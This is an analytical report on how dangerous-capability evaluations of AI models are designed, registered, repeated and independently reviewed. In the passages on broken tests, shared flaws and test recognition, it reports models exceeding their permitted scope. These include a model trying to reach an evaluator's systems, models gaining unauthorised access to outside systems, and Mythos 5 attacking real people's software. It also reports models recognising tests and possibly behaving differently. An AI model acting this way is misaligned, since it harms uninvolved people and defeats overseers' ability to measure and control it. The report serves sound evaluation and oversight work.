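AISI also estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. When it raised its token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, its estimate for the leading models rose from roughly two hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the higher limit than older ones, so a fixed limit may understate the danger more with each release. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance rose with computing effort without levelling off.

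The gap is not this large on every benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues found that going beyond the usual token budget added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam and on a set of advanced mathematics problems, though the second figure rests on only 12 problems. It added 0.3 points on both the medical benchmark and one of the software engineering benchmarks. AISI suspects that extra effort helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. If so, a token limit is more likely to explain a low score on a hacking test than an equally low score on a set of biology questions. Better tools and prompts could still raise either score.

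*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which changes in elicitation shifted performance on certain agent tasks much more than changes of model version did. Elicitation can also affect comparisons between models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that the gap between two of its models on ExploitBench narrowed when OpenAI raised the step limit from 300 to 600.

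Inflation and weak elicitation don't reliably cancel out. Shrinkage corrects for noise, and it would increase the error in a score that was already too low because of poor tools. An evaluator should therefore fix the elicitation first and then shrink the resulting estimate.

### Acting on one large effect or one small null

A decision-maker given a single study with a large effect should ask how many prompts, tasks and attempts the developer tried, and then shrink the estimate. This correction often won't change the immediate decision. In the invented trial, the corrected probability of danger is still about 62%, far above the 4.8% threshold for restricting a model. The correction matters more for longer-term choices, such as how much to spend on safeguards, because a rise of 13 points in novices' success implies about a third less harm than a rise of 20.

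The repeat should be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter, whatever the first trial reported. For a 10-point threshold, this means about 290 people per arm instead of 82. If that is too expensive, the team should at least plan for the corrected effect of 13 points, which requires about 180 per arm.

A small null study needs more care. In the invented trial, the developer's rule counted a 12-point gap as a safety finding. With the Cochrane prior, the corrected effect is about 7 points, and the chance that the true effect exceeds the threshold is 31%, up from about 19% before the trial. The result should therefore have made the developer more worried. If ten novices had succeeded in each arm, the chance would have fallen to about 4%, which is just low enough for release if the limit is 4.8%, but not if it is 1%.

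All of these figures assume that the trial used the model well. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends checking this with a positive control, in which evaluators run the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability and see how often they detect it. With the earlier figures of a 10% prior, 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a null result lowered the probability of danger to 2.4%. If the procedure detects the capability in the reference model only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to 8%, and the developer has learned almost nothing. Even a good positive control will overstate the procedure's sensitivity if the new model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

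Without a positive control, a decision-maker should treat a small null study as a reason to test again before release. For hacking agents, retesting with a higher token limit is often cheap. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run of up to 50 million tokens, and always less than $60. A developer can raise the limit until the success rate stops climbing, and report the full curve of success rate against tokens alongside the final score. Costs still add up across many hard tasks with several runs each, and AISI found that each further gain of the same size required doubling the tokens. But if a developer stops while the success rate is still rising, the final score depends on the developer's budget as much as on the model's ability.

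## Fixing the test and the decision rule in advance

Unless readers know an evaluation's original plan, they cannot tell whether the evaluator picked the luckiest of many prompts or gave up after one. Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, measures, analysis and decision rule before anyone sees the data. A public registration also shows that a study exists, which makes it harder to drop quietly if the result is unwelcome. Researchers can still run unplanned analyses, but *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends that they label these clearly and that reviewers treat them with more scepticism.

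### The evidence from medicine

The best-known evidence comes from heart disease trials. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. All the later teams had registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, before publishing, and none of the earlier teams had.

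Registering a trial meant declaring its main outcome in advance. Before that, researchers could measure many outcomes and present the most successful one as the point of the trial. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other cardiovascular measure improved significantly, so if researchers had still been free to choose the outcome afterward, the later success rate might have looked much like the earlier one.

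Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the drop. About the same share of the later trials used a placebo (64%, against 60% before), so they did not face tougher comparisons. A shortage of good new drugs is also an unlikely explanation, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that earlier studies had supported. Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Routine heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had begun to take a direct part in most of its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show from their data that registration caused the drop.

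About half of the earlier trials on their list measured a surrogate, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which is easier to change than the number of deaths or heart attacks. The drop remains without the surrogate trials. By a rough sorting, 7 of the 14 remaining earlier trials found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 remaining later ones. The trials' start dates weaken the case for registration, though. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before the registry opened in 2000, so those teams probably registered with their trials already under way.

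Other fields show no such drop. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered trials of cancer drugs favoured the new drug as often as unregistered ones. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found as many positive results and equally large effects in preregistered studies, although these had bigger samples. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* reports that positive results do seem to be rarer in registered reports, where a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before the results exist. Perhaps registration helps most when somebody checks the plan and the results are published whatever they show.

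### The choices open to an AI evaluator

An AI evaluator who has seen some results can still change:

- the version of the model, and which safeguards are active;
- the prompts, tools and computing budget;
- the number of attempts, and whether the best or the average counts;
- the scoring method;
- which tasks to discard as faulty, or which participants to exclude;
- the comparison group, such as novices, experts or an older model;
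- when to stop testing;
- the threshold itself.

The way a test is scored can hide a model's progress. OpenAI tested its o3 model on virology questions that required picking one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. The test's makers later recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that o3 scored 44% in that format and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI published its results before this recommendation, so it was not trying to conceal the gain, but a reader of its report would have seen no progress.

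Such choices add up quickly. Suppose the hypothetical uplift trial, with 50 novices in each arm, leaves three questions open: whether to count finished procedures or completed steps, whether to exclude novices who missed sessions, and whether to mark strictly or leniently. Two options for each question make eight possible analyses. Assume that each analysis has the error rates given earlier and that the results of any two have a correlation of 0.5. An evaluator who wants to report danger needs one significant result among the eight, while one who wants to report safety needs one that misses significance.

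| Open choices | Possible analyses | False alarms, if the evaluator looks for danger | Misses, if the evaluator looks for reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 41% |
| 1 | 2 | 4.5% | 57% |
| 2 | 4 | 7.8% | 72% |
| 3 | 8 | 12.5% | 83% |

(The false alarms concern a model that gives no help. The misses concern one that raises the success rate from 20% to 40%.)

Even an honest evaluator can bias a finding by choosing the analysis after seeing the results, because each choice can seem reasonable at that point. The problem is worse for findings that a model is safe, because a small trial nearly always contains some analysis that shows no statistically significant effect, and a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to prefer that analysis.

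A stricter significance level is a poor substitute for a fixed plan. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a level of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. At that level, the invented trial would detect the 20-point effect 26% of the time, down from 59%. If misses do more harm than false alarms, the stricter level makes the decision worse.

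### What to register

The table gives a workable registration for an uplift trial and for an automated hacking test. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Uplift trial | Automated test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model raise novices' success at a harmless laboratory procedure by 10 points or more? | Can the model solve at least 10% of expert-level hacking tasks unaided? |
| Threshold | Exact wording from the developer's framework, with its version and date | The same |
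| Model | One named version, safeguards off, no updates during the trial | One named version, safeguards off |
| Sample | 580 novices, with a definition of "novice" | 160 tasks, of which a random 100 are held out |
| Comparison | Internet access with AI tools blocked | An older model known to have the capability |
| Elicitation | The same training in using AI for everyone, before random assignment | Free on 60 development tasks, then frozen, with 50 million tokens and one attempt per held-out task |
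| Scoring | Procedure finished in time, judged by markers who do not know the arm | A program checks for the hidden string |
| Exclusions | None after assignment; dropouts count as failures | None after the run begins; crashed attempts run again |
| Stopping point | When the last novice finishes | After one pass through the held-out tasks |
| Analysis | Difference in success rates, with a 95% interval | Number solved, with a 95% upper limit |
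| Decision rule | Interval entirely below 10 points: safety finding. Otherwise, interval entirely above zero: danger finding. Anything else: inconclusive, so keep restrictions and test again | Four or fewer solved: safety finding. Five or more: restrict and test further |

If 20% of novices succeed with the internet alone, a trial with 290 novices in each arm has at least an 80% chance of flagging a model at the threshold, and of clearing one that gives no help. In the automated test, four successes in 100 put the upper limit on the success rate at about 9%, and five put it just above 10%. The "inconclusive" outcome keeps a developer from treating a vague result as reassurance. Evaluators should also date every later change to the plan, give the reason, and state who had seen which results by then.

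At least one large uplift trial has followed a public plan. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, registered their trial of 153 novices before it began. They registered a detailed analysis plan later, while the analysts still did not know who had used AI. They also registered in advance when they would draw public random numbers to assign participants, so outsiders could check that nobody had tampered with the assignment.

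Even so, Hong and colleagues replaced their statistical test because too few people succeeded for the original to be valid, and after the trial they lowered the pass mark for one laboratory task to a fifth of its original level. They disclosed both changes and made them before learning which arm had done better. On one task, the model's advantage had a p-value of 0.059 among all participants and 0.025 among those who attended nearly every session. Their plan had made the analysis of all participants the primary one, so they could not present the smaller figure as the main result. However, the trial tested whether AI helped at all and did not tie any result to a decision about a model.

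### What developers disclose

STREAM is a checklist for judging whether a developer's report on a model describes its tests in enough detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up the 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. The first version covers question sets and automated tasks about chemical and biological weapons, but not uplift trials or red-teaming.

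Evaluators should report the exact model version, the active safeguards, the prompting methods, the computing limits and the number of runs. They should explain any departure from a test's recommended scoring. They should also state which scores would indicate that the capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before or after the run.

Under STREAM, developers should also explain what results would have changed their overall conclusion, and whether they had registered those criteria publicly or with a credible outside body. In an example that McCaslin and colleagues wrote, a developer sends the British and American AI institutes five conditions before testing and promises to raise the model's risk rating if three of them hold. The conditions include an uplift of at least 30 percentage points and above-expert scores on two or more benchmarks. STREAM grades only the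 reporting, so a badly designed evaluation can still earn full marks.

Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best-documented evaluation in the Claude report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. None of the three reports fully described elicitation or gave concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how results would combine to produce a different verdict.

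All three auditors had helped to write STREAM, though they invited the companies to challenge their grades. The reports also came out before the checklist, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving. The audit is therefore a baseline for 2025, and later reports may score better.

### Leaving elicitation open

Elicitation is the hardest part to fix in advance. Nobody knows beforehand which prompts and tools will work best on a new model, so choosing them early could commit evaluators to a method that misses a dangerous capability.

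Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the scoring, analysis and decision rule at the start, while leaving elicitation open. They first split the tasks at random into a development set and a held-out set. They may try any prompt, tool or training method on the development tasks. They then freeze the best method, record it with a date, and run it once on the held-out tasks. They apply the decision rule only to the score from that run. If they revise the prompts after seeing the score and run the same tasks again, those tasks have become development tasks, and the evaluators need new held-out ones.

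Held-out tasks do not correct for weak elicitation, so the plan should also set a minimum elicitation effort and a stopping rule. For example, elicitation could continue until three successive improvements each add less than two points to the score.

Findings made outside the plan should count differently depending on whether they suggest that the model is dangerous or safe. If a model completes a dangerous task during unplanned exploration, the developer should act on that once the evaluators have ruled out a scoring error or leaked answers. If the model fails the task, that should not count towards release. A surprising subgroup result in an uplift trial should carry less weight than a completed task, because such results easily arise by chance, but it may justify a temporary restriction while another team tests the same subgroup.

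Some researchers doubt that uplift trials should aim for a single verdict. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that watching how volunteers use a model is more informative than testing whether uplift occurred. In that pilot, the AI system invented details about the laboratory equipment and badly confused the volunteers, which a success rate alone would not have revealed. The paper adds that uplift studies do not currently feed into "go/no-go" decisions. But developers do release and restrict models based on capability evaluations, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. A team can register one main outcome and still record its other observations, as long as it labels them as exploratory.

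### Sealed plans

A public plan can spoil the test it describes. If it contains the questions, they may end up in a model's training data, and a developer can use even a list of topics to decide what to train for or remove. For similar reasons, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers, gives developers only overall scores and forbids them to train on its questions.

Evaluators can instead seal the plan with a hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. They add a long random string to the plan, compute the hash and publish it with a date. The hash does not reveal the text, and the random string stops anyone from confirming a guess about it. When the evaluators later release the file or show it to an auditor, anyone who has it can recompute the hash, which will not match the published one if even one character has changed.

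This proves that the plan existed on a certain date, but not that it was the only one. A team could seal five plans with five different thresholds and later open whichever suits the result. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a sealed plan is any good. Both problems shrink if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, reads the plan, keeps a copy and publishes a numbered list of every plan it receives.

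Someone must also make sure the results are published. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that preregistration gives weak protection against selective reporting if researchers don't have to disclose the outcome. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, includes hashes of unpublished plans and covers whether evaluators ran unreported tests on earlier versions of the model. Without that information, a developer could test six versions under six unpublished plans and report only the least alarming result.

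### Thresholds that move

A fixed plan is of little use if the developer can rewrite the threshold it refers to. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks and checked whether each developer's own account of the revision mentioned each important change. For 64% of the changes, the developer did not make clear which commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the developer did not mention even the general kind of change.

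About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers left 70% of these changes unidentified, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Language models did much of the sorting and all of the reliability checks, and their labels often differed from Zhu's on whether an account had announced a change fully or only in part. The labels matched much better on which changes mattered and which weakened a commitment.

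Some thresholds no longer include numbers. Google DeepMind had described one level of danger as AI research and development "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates", though the company said it had "sharpened" its levels. An evaluator could have tested a model at least roughly against the first wording, but two evaluators with the same data could easily disagree about whether a model meets the second.

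Zhu's comparison does not show that any developer moved a threshold because a model was about to cross it. Outsiders would find that hard to establish because they rarely know when a company first saw its results. The timing of a change can still raise the question. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, the same month it reported that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

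Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a threshold, for example when a better threat model shows that a different skill matters. Under California law, a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Zhu argues that developers should also have to list every changed commitment and the direction of each change. For a model already in testing, the simplest safeguard is to apply the threshold quoted in the registration. If the developer has since adopted a new threshold, it can report the verdict under both.

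## Choosing what the second evaluation must do differently

A registered plan stops evaluators from adjusting a test to suit the results, but it can't fix a flaw in the test itself. Whoever orders a second evaluation therefore has to decide whether to change the people, the tasks, the access to the model or the elicitation. Each change can expose different errors and adds cost.

### Four degrees of independence

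| Repeat | Errors it can expose | Errors it will probably repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Same team, same test | Chance differences between runs | All the others |
| New team, same test | Slips in running or marking the test, choices missing from the first report, a slant towards the result the first team wanted | Leaked or broken tasks, weak elicitation written into the protocol |
| New team, new tasks | Leaked tasks, broken tasks, tasks that represent the skill badly | Limits on access and elicitation that both teams work under |
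| New team with deeper access and its own elicitation | Weak elicitation, safeguards that hide an ability | A wrong threat model, a model that behaves differently whenever it recognises a test |

Rerunning the same test is least useful when the test is broken. UK AISI describes a cyber evaluation that an accidental misconfiguration had made impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get at the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. A model that kept to the rules would have scored zero every time. By the rule of three, 300 failures in a row would seem to cap its success rate at 1%, but they would contain no information about its ability. A second team using the same files would also record a zero, and could miss the fault unless someone attempted the task by hand or ran it on a model known to have the skill.

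A new team running the same test has a better chance of catching ordinary mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) reports that outside teams following a developer's written procedure often find errors in how the developer carried it out. They may also find that small changes in a prompt move the score, or that the scoring method is biased. The Forum gives no examples or counts. It adds that the outside team may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rubrics, which are often hard to get. None of the three developer reports that Reed and colleagues audited fully described its elicitation, so nobody could have rerun those tests from the reports alone.

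New tasks remove the worry that the model has seen the answers, and they test whether the first result depended on an unrepresentative selection of problems. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

Deeper access matters most for safety findings. The institute asks developers for a "helpful only" version of the model, one not trained to refuse dangerous requests. It also wants to be able to switch off safeguards, train the model further, and talk regularly with the staff who know it best. Without this access, an outside team may mistake the model's refusals for inability.

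The institute wants to see the developer's results so that it can calibrate its tests, but an outside team that starts from the developer's prompts and scores may stop looking once it has matched them. The team can avoid this by using its own methods first, recording the score with a date, and only then asking for the developer's methods and running those too. If one side's prompts do better, the other side's elicitation was weak.

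### How much of a score is luck

Chance enters a score in several places, and a repeat reduces only the part that it varies. Suppose a model solves about half of a large class of hacking tasks, and that three things move the measured score. All the figures are invented:

- Teams differ in their prompts, tools and marking, with a standard deviation (SD) of 6 points.
- Tasks differ in difficulty, with an SD of 40 points.
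- Runs of the same task differ, with an SD of 30 points.

One team takes 100 tasks and runs each five times, which makes 500 runs. Each part of the variance shrinks in proportion to the number of teams, tasks or runs that share it, so the standard error of the average score is

√(6²/1 + 40²/100 + 30²/500) = √(36 + 16 + 1.8) = 7.3 points.

The same formula gives the other designs:

| Design | Teams | Tasks | Runs in total | Standard error |
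|---|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluation | 1 | 100 | 500 | 7.3 points |
| Same team, ten times as many runs | 1 | 100 | 5,000 | 7.2 points |
| Same team, 100 extra tasks | 1 | 200 | 1,000 | 6.7 points |
| Second team, same tasks | 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 5.9 points |
| Second team, new tasks | 2 | 200 | 1,000 | 5.2 points |
| Four teams, each with new tasks | 4 | 400 | 2,000 | 3.7 points |

Extra runs are usually the easiest thing to add because they take only computing time, but here they achieve almost nothing. Even if one team ran every possible task, its result would still have a standard error of 6 points, because the team's own habits would affect every task's result.

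The example also shows how error bars can mislead. If the developer calculates the margin from run-to-run variation alone, it will report a score of 50% plus or minus 2.6 points. Adding the variation from its choice of tasks widens the margin to about 8 points, and also adding the difference between teams widens it to about 14. A reader who sees only the narrow margin will think the model is well below a 60% threshold.

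The uncertainty from the choice of tasks doesn't apply if the claim concerns only these 100 tasks, and it largely cancels if the developer compares two models on the same tasks. It does apply when someone uses the score to measure hacking ability in general, which is how the score is used in most thresholds.

Two competent teams using different tasks will also disagree fairly often. The gap between their scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × 53.8), or about 10 points, so it will exceed 10 points about one time in three even if neither team makes a mistake.

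Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise conducted by the British institute. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. If each run had the same 21% chance of such actions, an evaluator would have seen nothing wrong about 79% of the time with one run and 31% of the time with five. More runs are well worth having for rare behaviour like this.

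Differences between teams can be far larger than 6 points. In Barnett and Thiergart's example of GPT-4 Turbo, the first team measured 5% and the second measured 71%. The average, 38%, would not be useful. Averaging makes sense when the gap comes from chance or lenient marking. When it comes from one team getting more out of the model, the higher score is the better estimate of what a capable attacker could do, provided the answers hadn't leaked and the marking was sound.

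Government institutes are well placed to measure how much a result depends on the team that ran the evaluation. The AI Security Institute wrote that it had begun joint testing with its American counterpart. If two institutes run the same tasks on the same model without comparing methods, they can subtract one institute's scores from the other's on each task. This removes the effect of task difficulty and leaves mostly the difference between the institutes. The difference on one model is a poor guide to the usual difference, so they would have to do this for several models, ideally with a third institute, and publish the scores for each task and run. If the institutes divide the tasks between them instead, they can cover more tasks, but they can't learn how much their results would have differed.

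### When both evaluations miss the same thing

More teams and tasks reduce the effect of luck, but they do much less about a flaw that every team shares. If two evaluations each miss 20% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, only 4% get past both.

Now suppose that half of each evaluation's misses come from a flaw they share. The flaw hides 10% of dangerous models from both. Among the other 90%, each evaluation misses 11.1% on its own, which brings its total back to 20%. Both therefore miss

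0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111² = 0.111,

or about 11%. A third evaluation with the same flaw lowers this only to 10.1%, and no number of further repeats can take it below 10%.

A second evaluation can be worse than the first and still help more, if it fails for different reasons. The last column assumes that one model in ten is dangerous and that each evaluation clears 90% of harmless models, with independent false alarms:

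| Second evaluation | Dangerous models missed by both | Probability of danger after two safety findings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% (missed by the first alone) | 2.4% (after one) |
| Misses 20%, half of them through a shared flaw | 11% | 1.5% |
| Misses 30%, independently | 6% | 0.8% |
| Misses 20%, independently | 4% | 0.5% |

With a 1% threshold, the developer could release the model after the weaker but independent test, but would have to keep restricting it after a repeat of the stronger one. The independent test could miss as many as 55% of dangerous models and still leave no more undetected than the repeat would. This is a reason to prefer a rough test that uses a different method over a polished copy of the first test. But nobody knows how many misses two real evaluations share, so the choice has to be based on knowing where shared flaws come from.

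### Where shared flaws come from

Leaked test items are the most familiar source. Running the evaluation can cause the leak, because a developer that stores the prompts sent to its model will have a copy of the test. The AI Security Institute therefore wants developers to guarantee that they won't log its tests. A developer that has seen a private test could train on it without anyone intending to cheat.

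Teams may also use the same tools and suppliers. The institute wrote its tests in Inspect, software that it released free for other evaluators. Shared software makes results easier to compare, but a fault in it could affect many teams at once. A common supplier caused trouble at Anthropic. Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents, all during cybersecurity evaluations that the same outside partner had built. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

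Those incidents involved harm rather than a wrong score, although a model with unexpected internet access might also find help that its evaluators never meant it to have. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling material to share with METR, it came across more transcripts, which contained the fourth. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Preparing for an outside check therefore exposed a gap in the first search before METR had read anything.

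When two evaluations share a limit on elicitation, the problem is harder to notice because nothing looks broken. If two teams stop a model after 10 million tokens, they will agree that it can't solve the tasks that AISI's models solved only with 50 million. They may have chosen the same limit because it is customary or because their budgets are similar. A second evaluation should use a different limit, preferably a much higher one, even if this makes the two scores less comparable.

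Another way to break the pattern, proposed by some researchers, is to train the model further on examples of the dangerous task so that it shows abilities it would otherwise withhold. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this may work for known kinds of software flaw, but point out that evaluators have no examples of attacks that haven't been invented yet. They also argue that evaluators can get ahead of likely attackers by using access the attackers lack, which helps only while the model's weights stay secure.

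### Models that recognise a test

Recent models often notice when they are being tested, whichever team runs the test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which examines how a model chooses to behave. The figure doesn't measure how often the model acted differently as a result. It also can't be carried over to capability evaluations, such as tests of hacking or biology, which examine what a model can do.

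Anthropic's own figure for the same model is narrower, because it counts only transcripts in which awareness of the test was linked to a concrete choice the model made. The company's investigators used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, on transcripts of automated behavioural tests. A second model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that the readings showed such a link. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, and three earlier models did so in 32% to 36%. Anthropic reports little about the direction or size of the effect on those choices, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

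Neither figure shows that Mythos 5.2 deliberately underperformed in capability evaluations, a problem that more tests of the same kind would not solve.

A second evaluation could instead measure how much the setting affects the score. The evaluators would prepare each task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and assign the versions at random. If the true success rates were 50% and 40%, the evaluators would need about 385 independent runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A clear gap would show that the score depends on the setting. Finding no gap would be harder to interpret, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

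A model's written reasoning about its situation isn't a reliable measure either. During the British institute's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into software belonging to real people uninvolved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

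Anthropic analysed the same incident separately, a rare case of a developer and an outside team studying one event. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they more often recognised that they were in a test. Either explanation predicts good behaviour in every test the model recognises, so another team with another simulation can't determine which is right. Evaluators would have to vary how test-like the setting is, or look at how the newer models behave in real use.

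### Reviews and repeated experiments

Companies and journalists often describe any outside involvement as independent evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum separates three purposes. Confirmation checks the developer's own work, robustness testing attacks the same question by other methods, and supplementation lends the developer expertise or staff. Within these it describes several kinds of work, and for anyone counting replications the important difference is whether the outsiders produce new results:

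| Kind of assessment | What the outsiders do | New test results? |
|---|---|---|
| Replication testing | Rerun the developer's evaluations | Yes |
| Methodology review | Judge whether the tests measure the dangerous skill | No |
| Holistic review | Judge whether the evidence supports the safety conclusion | No |
| Open-ended assessment | Test the model by methods of their own | Yes |
| Adversarial testing | Try to get past the safeguards | Yes |
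| Supplementation | Help design or run the developer's tests | Yes, but as part of the first evaluation |

Each kind misses something. A methodology review can show that a "capture the flag" exercise tests puzzle-solving more than attack skills, but the Forum acknowledges that such a review won't catch errors that appear only when the test runs. A holistic review relies on documents, which describe how a safeguard should work, not how it works in practice. Open-ended assessments vary in quality because few people are skilled in elicitation and also know a field such as biology. Adversarial testing mostly tests safeguards, so a failed attack doesn't show what the model could do without them.

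The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a critical threshold. This needs care, because that distance is usually estimated from the developer's own evaluation. GPT-4 Turbo looked far from dangerous when it scored 5%. Weak elicitation produces low scores, which would get the lightest check under the Forum's advice. The Forum's members also decide when to bring in assessors and how much to let them do.

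METR's October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is a good example of a check on reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of its August 2026 report, ran no new experiments for the review, and call it relatively lightweight.

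The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but they disagreed about the reason. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Counting only the verdicts would hide that the review relied more than Anthropic did on the claim that the models couldn't do much harm, and didn't retest that claim. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its assessment, that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

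A review like this can change how much the first result should count, whereas a repeated experiment supplies another result to multiply into the odds. In the earlier example, a safety finding from an evaluation with 80% sensitivity lowered the probability of danger from 10% to 2.4%. If a reviewer shows that the evaluation probably detects only half of dangerous models, the probability falls only to 5.8%, and a developer with a 4.8% threshold can no longer release the model, even though nobody has run any new tests. The review can't lower the probability below the 2.4% that the first result would justify at its best.

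Some reviewers also bring their own results. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it. Its confidence came partly from its own evaluations of the model and partly from the lack of public reports that anyone had used the model to automate a key field of research. Its agreement therefore carried more weight than if it had only read the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) goes beyond reviewing one company's case and gives METR's own assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

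A reviewer can agree that the overall risk is low and still doubt that a model is below a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. When a rule ties safeguards to thresholds, the decision to apply them depends on the second judgement.

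### Payment, access and the right to publish

Independence also depends on the terms of the work. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, though companies have given it access to models and free tokens. Of the 15 model evaluation reports listed there, 12 were done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. An evaluator that wants to test a closed model before release needs the developer's consent, which the developer can withhold next time, so the evaluator depends on the developer even if it isn't paid.

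Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should have expertise and should neither own a share of the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, a consulting firm it names as an evaluator, fits these conditions poorly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic argues that the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but says that neither source exists yet. These ties don't show that Accenture's findings will be biased, but a sceptical reader would have less reason to believe a finding of safety from Accenture than one from an unpaid team. A finding of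 danger from Accenture would be more credible, because it would go against both companies' interests.

Access has improved quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools. They can see things no outside tester could, such as how staff use unreleased models. But they depend on Anthropic's systems and records, so a fault in those records could mislead both METR and Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

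Rights to publish have changed too. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed their text. But a reader of several such reviews can't know how many others a company has blocked. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish without a veto under the new arrangement. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

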